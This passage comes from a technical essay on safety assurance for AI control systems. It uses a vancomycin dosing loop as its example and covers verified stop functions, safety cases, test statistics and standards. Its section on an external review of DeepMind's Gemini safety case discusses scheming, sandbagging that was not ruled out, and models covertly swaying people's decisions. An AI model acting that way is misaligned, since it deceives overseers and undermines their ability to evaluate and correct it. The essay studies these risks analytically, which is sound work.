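The unsafe control actions in the study would also be hard to turn into formulas about the network. The network has no "obstacle avoidance" command, so the researchers can only infer from the flight path whether the drone was avoiding anything. The distance limit is much easier to formalise, as $G(\text{distance} \ge 0.25)$. A closed-loop prover like those in section 4 could try to prove this formula if someone supplied a plant model of the drone and the wind.

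### Verifying a small safety function instead

Engineers who cannot verify a controller can put a simple safety function between it and the machine, and verify that function instead. In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) built one for a wheeled robot that inspects nuclear sites. Unverified navigation software drives the robot, while a separate program monitors its laser range sensor. The robot must stop immediately if it detects an obstacle within 5 centimetres.

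A tool called FRET translated this requirement from structured English into temporal logic:

$$G(\text{too close} \rightarrow F\,\text{stopped})$$

The formula requires the robot to stop "eventually" instead of "immediately", because Benjumea and colleagues' model checker does not support explicit deadlines. At half a metre per second, the robot covers 5 centimetres in a tenth of a second. A robot that stops only after hitting the wall would satisfy the formula. The researchers acknowledge this limitation and leave deadlines to future work.

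The model checker verified that if the stop program believes the robot is too close to an obstacle, it will eventually believe the robot has stopped. But the program's only plan is to send the stop signal and then record that the robot has stopped, whether or not the wheels have stopped, so the property is true almost by construction. The simulated inputs in the printed verification code also never include "too close". If nothing else in the full code supplies it, the property is trivially true because its condition never arises.

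Their other proof is more informative. It concerns a small program that passes the navigation software's speed commands to the wheels. They used the verification language Dafny to prove that this program sends a speed of zero while a stop is in force, whatever the navigation software commands, and otherwise passes each command on unchanged. But they proved this for a Dafny model of the program, and the robot runs a Python version. In the model, a stop lasts until a message cancels it, while Benjumea and colleagues describe the Python version as resuming once stop signals cease. That difference could matter if the connection carrying the stop signals broke during a stop.

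Neither proof covers sensor errors, message delays or wheels that do not respond. The stop program should also be independent of the software it guards, but in the prototype both use the same sensor and computer, so a single fault could disable both. In laboratory tests, the researchers moved obstacles into the robot's path and the robot stopped every time, though they do not give the number of trials.

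Benjumea and colleagues say that a full safety argument would have to define which states are safe, how the robot recovers and how the system tolerates faults. It would also have to show that the stop program and the navigation software are safe together. Stopping does not always make the robot safe, because it may stop in a hazardous place. An STPA could help, because analysts would treat "stop" as a command like any other and ask when it would lead to a hazard, for example when the robot would block the only exit.

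A similar safety function could limit vancomycin doses. Section 6 described a network that orders 800 mg at a level of 12.4 mg/L because of a narrow spike. At that level the overdose rule permits at most (20 − 12.4)/0.015485, or about 491 mg. A few lines of software could reduce the order to 490 mg, which would rule out that overdose without anyone having to verify the network.

Like the dosing proof, the calculation would be wrong for a patient whose kidneys had failed. A ward also has no safe fallback like stopping the robot, because withholding every doubtful dose would leave the infection untreated.

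## Evidence needed before deployment

A hospital could have the hazard analysis from section 2, a proof about the network and a dose limiter like the one in section 7, and still not know whether to let the system treat patients. In many safety-critical industries, engineers write a safety case to put such pieces together and decide whether they are enough.

### Claims, evidence and defeaters

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, describe a safety case in terms of claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the software never orders a dose on an out-of-date blood level". Evidence is a test result, a proof or another record that establishes a fact. An argument is the reasoning that leads from evidence, or from smaller claims, to a larger claim. They form a tree, with one claim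 about the whole system at the top and evidence at the bottom. Real trees are large, with an average of 370 claims, pieces of evidence and objections in the six published cases that Diemert and Weber (2026) sampled in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*.

The objections, called defeaters, are reasons the argument might fail. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes reasons to think a claim is false from reasons to doubt it. If a patient in the trial went above the safe limit, that rebuts the claim that the system prevents overdoses. If the laboratory's analyser gave low readings throughout the trial, the claim may still be true, but the trial no longer supports it.

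Developers of a safety case have to address every defeater they find. They can refute it with evidence, change the system, or accept it as a remaining doubt and explain why the risk is small. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) reports that engineers describe defeaters inconsistently and have no standard way to document them, and it proposes a standard form.

### A safety case for the dosing loop

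The top claim has to name the system, the patients and the harms. For the dosing loop it might be: "In adults who start treatment with stable kidneys and no vancomycin in their blood, the dosing system on this ward causes no more kidney injury, untreated infection or infusion reactions than the ward's present practice." Comparing the system with present practice gives the hospital a measurable standard. But, as Lee and colleagues point out, often nobody has certified the baseline as safe. Kidney damage from vancomycin is already common (section 1), so doing no worse than present practice is not a demanding standard.

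The claims below would support the top claim. The example is an illustration, like the hazard analysis in section 2.

| Claim | Evidence | A defeater to look for |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The analysis covers the hazards and scenarios that matter | A control structure reviewed by ward staff; a hazard log with an argument for its completeness | A pharmacist also adjusts doses and is missing from the diagram |
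| 2. No dose ordered on a fresh, accurate reading takes a modelled patient above the limit | Proofs with certificates that a separate program can check | Someone changed the network or its settings file after the check |
| 3. The plant model does not understate the concentration in real patients | Measured blood levels from patients whose data played no part in building the model | A patient's kidneys fail during treatment |
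| 4. The installed software and the pump enforce the rules on timing, alarms and infusion speed | Model checking; fault-injection tests | A repeated old result keeps restarting the alarm's clock |
| 5. Staff carry out orders and answer alarms, and patients do at least as well as before | Trials with clinicians | Staff pay less attention once the trial is over |
| 6. If an assumption fails, someone finds out in time to act | Monitors, tested with deliberate faults | The monitor relies on the same faulty blood test as the controller |

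Most of these claims come from hazard analysis, and formal verification settles the second. The third to sixth restate the premises of the proof (see section 6) as things the hospital can measure.

The hazard log connects the parts of the safety case. Each entry names a hazard, the unsafe control action, the loss scenario, the requirement that prevents it, and the test or proof that shows the requirement works. The references in section 2 already trace each requirement back to a loss, and the log also links it to the test report. The argument that the log is complete could include a comparison of two teams' lists, as described in section 3, and a search of hospital incident reports for overdoses that no entry would have prevented.

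Sirman and colleagues' proof cannot support claim 2 because it covers swallowed doses, not infusions. The engineers would need a new plant equation and a new proof, probably using much the same induction. They should store the solver's certificate with digital fingerprints of the network and the settings file. The dosing software can then check the fingerprints at startup and stop if either file has changed.

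For claim 3, the hospital has to check how often a measured level exceeds the model's upper prediction, because a model that is right on average could still predict too low a level for half the patients. The hospital also needs samples from around the time of the peak. If the ward's records contain only levels from just before each dose, the hospital can't learn much from them about the highest level a patient reached.

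In a fault-injection test, engineers run the installed software in a simulated ward and introduce faults on purpose. They might resend an old blood level every half hour, remove the sampling time from a result, or delay the nurse's confirmation by eleven hours. The hazard log specifies what the software should do in each case. Since loss scenarios combine causes, some tests should combine faults.

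Trials can start with the controller only recommending doses while clinicians choose them. This is safe and shows how often they disagree. But because each patient receives the clinician's dose, this stage can't show what the controller's doses would have done over a whole course of treatment. Later stages have to give patients the controller's doses, first with a clinician approving each one and then without approval.

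The monitors are hardest to get right. The patient with failing kidneys in section 6 received 517 mg when the drug level was 12 mg/L. Twelve hours later, the plant model predicted 7.1 mg/L, but the blood test showed 17.7 mg/L. Any sensible monitor would raise an alarm at this difference and stop the next dose, but by then the patient had already been over the limit. A monitor that tracks kidney tests might warn earlier, so the hospital would probably want both kinds of monitor.

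After an alarm, the monitor has to hand over to a clinician, because simply stopping the drug is not safe, as section 7 explained. The evidence therefore has to include the clinician's response time.

### What failure-free tests can show

Suppose every trial has the same probability $p$ of failure and the trials are independent. The probability of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean series would happen only 5% of the time:

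$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 3,000 trials without a failure, testers can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. One failure in 3,000 trials raises the bound to about 1 in 630.

Small tests are weak evidence of safety. The drone in section 7 got past a single tree in all 20 runs, which is consistent with a failure rate of up to 14%. If its 95% success rate in moderate wind means 19 successes in 20 runs, the failure rate in those conditions could be as high as 22%.

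For the most dangerous systems, engineers commonly aim for a failure rate of around one in a billion. If that means one failure per billion hours of operation, demonstrating it by testing alone would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one machine.

The formula also depends on what counts as a trial. Suppose 60 patients each receive 50 doses and none of the 3,000 doses causes an overdose. If failures occur at random across doses, the bound is 1 in 1,000 doses. But failures may be concentrated in patients who clear the drug slowly, in which case the hospital has run only 60 trials. Up to 5% of patients could clear the drug this slowly, and every dose they receive could be unsafe, so the failure rate per dose could also be as high as 5%.

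A failure rate estimated in simulation applies only to the simulator. A developer could run a million simulated trials without a failure and claim a failure rate below 3 in a million. But if every simulated patient clears the drug at a fixed rate, the trials leave out patients whose kidneys are failing. Suppose 2% of real patients have failing kidneys, and the controller overdoses half of them. The real failure rate is then 1 in 100, and running more simulations would not reveal it.

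A clean record can also stop being relevant when the mix of patients changes. If only 30 of 3,000 successful courses of treatment were in patients with poor kidneys, the bound on the failure rate for that group is 9.5%. If the hospital then moves the system to an intensive care unit where 40% of patients have poor kidneys, the overall failure rate there could be nearly 4%, about 40 times the original bound.

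A proof makes testing more efficient because nobody has to try the network on patients to find a narrow spike in its output. Trials can focus on assumptions that cannot be checked mathematically, and the hospital can include more patients from the groups it knows least about.

### Leveson's objection

Leveson is a prominent critic of safety cases, notably in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). One of her objections is confirmation bias. A team asked to argue that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is safe and overlook evidence that it isn't. For example, the dosing team could run its trial only on patients with healthy kidneys and truthfully report that no one had an overdose.

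*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) notes that her criticisms match those of Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry into the 2006 loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft over Afghanistan. Haddon-Cave judged that the safety case engineers had written for the Nimrod "missed the key dangers" and was "virtually worthless as a safety tool". MIT's *risk management in the oil and gas industry* recounts that he blamed a culture of paper safety at the expense of real safety.

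Leveson also claimed that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* calls this claim bold. Alone, it is weak evidence against safety cases, since offshore drilling could be more dangerous than other industries for many other reasons. The Nimrod inquiry is better evidence because it examined the safety case itself, but it shows only that a bad safety case can do harm.

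Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reply that some objections rest on false premises, such as the idea that engineers write a safety case only at the end of development, but they accept that confirmation bias is a credible concern. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) is more pessimistic and reports research showing that the bias is extremely difficult or even impossible to avoid entirely.

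In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), the critical-software specialists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby set out a method for writing safety cases. Whoever writes a case must search from the start for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might be wrong, and record what they find. They can also write a counter-case, which argues that the top claim is false. Outside reviewers help too, but Bloomfield and Rushby note that they typically review a case only occasionally, and mostly near the end.

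A counter-case partly answers this objection, because it gives somebody the job of finding the patients with bad kidneys. But, as *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) points out, the search relies on analysts' judgement and creativity, so it is open to the same bias. A team that believes in its system may find only defeaters that it can refute. The remedy seems much stronger when the people looking for defeaters have no stake in the result.

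### An outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case

In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) reviewed the safety case that Google DeepMind had published for its language model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The top claim was that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that a scheming model would need both the stealth of a top human expert and a basic awareness of its own situation, and used tests to argue that Gemini lacked at least one of them.

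Six reviewers spent about one day a week on the case for three months. Following Leveson's advice, they set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy. They first read the case separately, to avoid influencing each other, and then examined its scope and logic. They drew their own model of the system, identified four routes to severe harm, assessed the test evidence and wrote three counter-cases.

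They praised DeepMind for publishing the case and for arguing more explicitly than most companies do. But much of what an engineer would expect was missing:

- DeepMind did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers had to supply thresholds of their own, such as losses above $1 billion.
- They could not tell whether the claim covered only the language model or also its tools, memory and safeguards.
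- The case was for "internal deployment", which could mean a few researchers or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.
- DeepMind published no hazard analysis or safety requirements with the case.
- DeepMind listed defeaters of its own but did not explain why the remaining risks were acceptable.

The reviewers suggest that developers supply a model of the environment, such as Leveson and Thomas's control structure. This diagram would show who can give the AI system a task, who reviews its work and who can stop it.

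The reviewers also disputed the claim that severe harm requires great stealth. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. Ordinary checks failed to catch the fault, even though nobody was hiding it. This is a good counterexample to DeepMind's premise that people under normal oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers' other main example, a 2012 software error that lost the trading firm Knight Capital about $460 million, is weaker because the loss falls short of their own threshold.

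The reviewers found moderate support for the claim that Gemini performs poorly on the test tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks the dangerous abilities in real use. DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model does badly on purpose. DeepMind's own results also raised doubts about human oversight. In one test, models swayed people's decisions 35% to 56% of the time without detection.

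The reviewers asked developers for the following, among other things:

- a hazard log with an argument for its completeness
- numerical targets for reducing each risk
- a plan that links every safety requirement to a test
- the developer's own view of which parts of the argument are weakest
- a statement of what evidence or changes would overturn the conclusion

They would also like trusted reviewers to run tests themselves. These requests apply to the dosing loop almost unchanged, which suggests that the general approach is still useful where the mathematics doesn't carry over.

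The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had published it as research, and they judged it by the stricter standard. They had little contact with DeepMind, so some of the missing documents may exist inside the company.

The person who signs a good safety case may not understand it, especially if a language model wrote much of the text. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) propose that decision-makers write a statement of what they understand and what they don't. Examiners would then test whether the decision-makers can explain the argument, predict what the system will do and say what would change their minds. For example, a hospital director might have to predict what the controller does when a patient's kidneys fail. The researchers designed such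 tests but did not try them on real decision-makers.

### Whether confidence can have a number

The top claim of a safety case may be wrong, so many researchers have tried to calculate how confident a reader should be in it. Usually, experts assign a probability to each piece of evidence, and a formula combines these into a probability for the claim.

Multiplying the confidence in each part of a safety case gives discouraging results. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, examined a fragment of a case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks, in which all seven components had to be true. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, they needed 99.3% confidence in each component, since $0.993^7 \approx 0.95$. They doubted that experts could honestly be so sure about future events. The published cases that Diemert and Weber counted have 110 pieces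 of evidence on average. With 99.3% confidence in each, the same multiplication would give 46% confidence in the conclusion.

Bloomfield and Rushby once recommended this formula, but in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025) they withdraw it for general use because it always gives very low confidence in the top-level claim and takes little account of how the argument works. Their new method considers what share of the doubts about a claim each piece of evidence removes. If simulation removes 80% of the doubts about the alarm software and model checking removes 80% of the rest, together they remove 96%, whereas multiplying 80% by 80% would give 64%.

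Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, are much more sceptical. At NASA, they examined twelve earlier methods and looked for cases in which each gave an implausible answer. One method calculated confidence in a system's safety from the argument that its engineers had eliminated every hazard on a list. When Graydon and Holloway lowered confidence in the list's completeness from 99.9% to 0.01%, confidence in safety fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%, even though the list was now assumed to be almost certainly incomplete.

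Bloomfield and Rushby show that their method handles this example sensibly. It multiplies by confidence in the list, so the result falls from 89.9% to 0.009%. They would also reject the second argument before calculating anything, because they assign numbers only to arguments that have passed a logical check.

Bloomfield and Rushby's answer to another example is less convincing. If a formula averages confidence of 95% in one claim and 50% in another, it gives 72.5%. Splitting the stronger claim into ten parts, each still at 95%, raises the average to 90.9%. They call this contrived, because experts would have less confidence in each part than in the whole. That is reasonable, but it relies on experts to correct for a flaw in the formula. Avoiding known counterexamples also doesn't show that a method's numbers are accurate. Graydon and Holloway wanted controlled experiments or historical studies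 before anyone used such numbers to approve a critical system.

A single probability can also hide why people are unsure. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, use separate numbers for belief, disbelief and uncertainty. With $r$ observations for a claim and $s$ against it, these are

$$b = \frac{r}{r+s+2}, \qquad d = \frac{s}{r+s+2}, \qquad u = \frac{2}{r+s+2}$$

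Suppose the claim is that clinicians answer alarms in time. If nobody has tested this, uncertainty is 1. If clinicians answered 50 alarms in time and missed 50, belief and disbelief are both 0.49, and uncertainty is 0.02. With a neutral prior, the single probability is 50% in both cases, but the hospital should run a drill in the first and redesign the alarm in the second.

Diemert and Weber estimate that these methods take 13 to 26 hours of work for a case with about 350 nodes, with the lowest estimate for their own method, Certus. All three estimates depend heavily on their assumption that an expert needs five minutes for each judgement about a piece of evidence, which seems optimistic when the evidence is a clinical trial.

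Even a rough number can help show where the risk lies. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest combining the risk if the argument is right with the risk if it is wrong. Suppose a hospital is 95% confident in its case. If the case is right, 1 course of treatment in 100,000 ends in a serious overdose, and if it is wrong, 1 in 100 does. The overall risk is then

$$0.95 \times 0.00001 + 0.05 \times 0.01 \approx 0.0005$$

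or about 1 in 2,000. Nearly all of this comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong, so the hospital would gain far more by checking its premises than by improving the proven figure. The 95% itself is still a guess. The reviewers of DeepMind's case considered numerical scores for the test evidence and decided against reporting them, because the judgements behind them were too subjective.

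### What regulators and standards accept

ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, requires manufacturers to identify hazards, estimate and control the risks, and judge the risk that remains. It defines risk by probability and severity, while STPA assigns no probabilities. But when nobody can estimate the probability, as is common with software errors, the standard lets manufacturers evaluate the possible consequences instead, so an STPA can supply part of the required record. The 2014 guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on infusion pumps goes further and recommends that manufacturers submit a safety case. Neither document requires a formal proof, and a proof would not replace clinical evidence.

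In the European Union, the dosing software would probably also count as high-risk under the AI Act. The Act requires risk management, testing and human oversight for such systems, so the clinician's ability to take over would be part of the evidence. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that these duties will now start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system. The later date is for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, which under the original Act included medical devices.

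For road vehicles, ISO 26262 requires manufacturers to write a safety case. It assigns hazards to levels from A to D according to how severe the harm would be, how often people are exposed to it and whether the driver could prevent it. It recommends formal verification, among other methods, for software at the two highest levels. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise without any fault, such as a camera misreading a scene, and describes STPA as one way to find them.

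Aircraft software has to meet DO-178C, which requires more evidence when a failure would be more dangerous. Its supplement DO-333 allows developers to use formal proof instead of some reviews and tests. However, under DO-178C developers must still trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and nobody can trace a requirement to specific weights in a neural network.

None of these standards would let a developer deploy the dosing network based on a hazard analysis or a proof alone. Barrett, Fox and colleagues found in early 2025 that no comparable standard defined how much evidence is enough for the most advanced general-purpose AI, so developers had to decide for themselves.

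### When to reopen the argument

A safety case applies to one version of a system in one setting. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI that controls physical machines, warns that nobody can presume old evidence is still valid after a material change. Not every change requires starting again, though, because the structure of the argument shows which evidence depends on what:

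| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Retrained network or new settings file | The network check and the fault-injection tests; the induction still holds |
| New safe limit or dosing interval | The proof, and the trials if typical doses change |
| New patients, such as children or intensive care | The hazard analysis, the patient-data checks, the network check if inputs leave the proven ranges, and the trials |
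| New blood analyser or laboratory software | The bounds on sensor error and the fault-injection tests |
| Continuous infusion instead of separate doses | The plant model, the proof, the hazard analysis and the trials |
| Fewer nurses, or clinicians who no longer check the system | The control structure and the alarm drills |
| A serious incident that no entry in the hazard log would have prevented | The hazard analysis from its first step |

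The hospital should agree on measurable triggers for action before treating the first patient. For instance, it might suspend the controller if more than 1 in 100 blood levels exceed the plant model's upper prediction, or if clinicians take longer than the agreed time to answer alarms. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) goes further, using performance measurements to update confidence in the safety argument while the system runs.

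Gradual changes are easy to miss. If a ward admits slightly older patients every year, no month looks different from the last. Comparing each month's patients with those in the original trial, instead of with the previous month's, would reveal the change.

Lee and colleagues point out that many AI applications depend on a language model from another company, which may update it without notice. The application's developer then cannot freeze the version that passed the tests. A safety case for a general-purpose model may also rest on the model lacking certain abilities, which its developers are often working to improve. DeepMind's reviewers therefore asked for an explanation of how long such a case should last.

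Under US law, a device manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" that describes future modifications and how the manufacturer will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. For the dosing network, the plan might permit retraining on more data, provided that the new network passes the same proof and performs at least as well on stored patient records. Adding kidney function as a sixth input would probably need a new application, because it changes the patient information the network uses and therefore which commands could be unsafe.
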